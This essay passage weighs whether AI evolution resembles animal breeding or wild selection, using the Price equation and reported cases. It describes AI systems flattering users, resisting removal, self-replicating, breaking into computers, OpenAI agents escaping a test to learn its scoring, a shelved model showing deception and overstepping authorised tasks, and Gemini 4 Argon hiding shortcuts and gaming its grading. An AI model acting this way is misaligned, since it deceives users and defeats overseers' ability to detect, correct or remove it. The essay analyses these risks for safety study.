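Unlike Belyaev's institute, AI companies have to outsell rivals, so selection acts on the companies as well as on their models, and a careful company may lose to a careless one. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards and courts award damages. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses, and therefore more ways to fail, and because engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft.

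Müller and colleagues argue that even if companies select for docility, users and online platforms may select for systems that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that having many selectors isn't the same as having none, since thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan. Boudry also argues that because different people want different things, a single selfish type is less likely to take over.

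An equation that Harris uses, named after the geneticist George Price, helps to separate the two influences:

change in a trait's average = effect of selection + effect of changes between generations

Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users. Customers like this, so each flattering assistant leads to 1.2 new ones and each candid assistant to 1. Selection alone then raises the flattering share from 50% to 54.5%. If developers also retrain a tenth of the flattering assistants to be candid, the share ends up at 49.1%. In this example, flattery spreads if developers retrain less than about 8% of the flattering assistants per generation, and declines if they retrain more. Hendrycks and Boudry can both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how large each effect will be.

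Selection by people can also produce results that nobody wants. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Suppose that half of all AI systems are easy to remove from a business and half are hard to remove, and that each year companies drop 20% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If they fill the gaps with copies of the remaining systems, the hard ones make up 76% of the total after ten years. People made every decision, but none of them was trying to get a system that is hard to remove. This example supports Hendrycks better than his comparison with lions does, because it doesn't require people to lose control over how AI systems reproduce.

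Even without human control, selection wouldn't necessarily favour pure selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems whose reproduction depends partly on human support. Helping people slows a system's immediate reproduction but strengthens the people who maintain it. Selection favours whatever grows most over many good and bad periods, which can be a mixture of helping and selfishness.

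As an invented example, suppose purely self-directed systems double in good periods and shrink to 0.4 times their number in bad ones, while helpful systems shrink to 0.9 times in good periods and grow to 1.2 times in bad ones. Over one good and one bad period, the self-directed systems are multiplied by 0.8 and the helpful ones by 1.08. A lineage that behaves each way half the time is multiplied by 1.45 × 0.8, or 1.16, so it outgrows both. This result depends on AI continuing to need people, and according to the paper, mutual benefit alone isn't enough to make selection favour helpful behaviour.

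### Going feral

Domesticated animals can escape and start breeding on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems did this, and competed for computing power over many generations, they could become selfish and dangerous. Godfrey-Smith's framework includes a similar case. Our cells descend from free-living ancestors that competed with one another. A body suppresses nearly all competition among its cells, and cancer develops when some of them start competing again.

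One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and seldom attack people, because they keep many of the traits breeders selected. AI that began docile might likewise stay fairly docile after escaping. Feral cats are a less comforting example, since they helped wipe out many of Australia's small native mammals. People are safe from them mainly because cats are small.

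Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating systems. Both sides agree that trying to remove such systems could make those that remain harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistance. If a million copies are running and 10 can evade detection, a clean-up that deletes all the others leaves only copies that can evade it.

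Boudry doubts that this would end in catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that humans exterminated many large animals, including mammoths, but argues that people, unlike those animals, would have well-behaved AI systems to defend them against feral AI. This again depends on whether those systems keep working for people.

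In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another of Boudry's readers said that this had erased the line between domesticated and feral. But an escaped animal founds a feral population only if it breeds, and breaking into a computer isn't enough for that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which makes them look more like animals bred for competitions than wild ones.

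AI systems might also take over the design and selection of their own successors, which would fit neither wild selection nor domestication. Boudry and Friederich say that this wouldn't be blind evolution, since the systems would plan it. But people would no longer be the breeders, and the systems' foresight would help people only if the systems wanted what people want.

### Two cases from autumn 2026

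Developers' recent decisions are better evidence of how they select models than fox domestication is. Reuters (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

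The domestication model predicts this decision. Despite strong competition, the company acted like a breeder who finds a bad trait in an animal and declines to breed from it. The decision counts against any version of Hendrycks's argument in which companies always yield to commercial pressure. But it is a single decision, and we don't know how many doubtful models companies have released.

Rejecting a model also helps only if the next one is actually better, because repeated testing gives unsafe models more chances to pass. If each unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven will pass is 52%. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, passed by luck.

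The other case shows how selection can go wrong even when people fully control it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dog trainers similarly warn that punishing a dog for growling may produce a dog that bites without warning.

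Google's model hadn't escaped or reproduced, so the episode isn't evidence of wild selection, and it involved training one model rather than choosing between models. But it weakens the reassuring form of the domestication argument, in which developers notice deceit and remove it. Here training penalised the visible sign of a fault, and more of the fault became hidden. Google did notice, and it cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

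### Observations that would favour each model

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. Several observations would help decide between the two comparisons.

| What to observe | Favours breeding | Favours wild selection |
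|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copies last only while people choose to run them | Copies keep multiplying after people withdraw support |
| Removal | Faults become rarer after developers remove them | Each clean-up leaves systems that are harder to delete |
| Competition | Companies that hold back faulty models keep their customers | Those companies lose ground, and others stop holding models back |
| Spread of traits | Systems differ according to what their makers and users want | The same self-protective traits spread everywhere, though nobody wanted them |

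The rows on competition and the spread of traits are less decisive than the others, because unconscious selection could produce the same results while people still control all the copying. Bad behaviour alone doesn't distinguish wild selection from domestication either, since breeders have produced dangerous dogs. If future AI systems misbehave mostly in ways that their developers' tests miss, the most likely explanation is breeding with poor tests, and developers could improve the tests. But if copies keep reappearing after people delete them, and are harder to find each time, better tests before release won't solve the problem.
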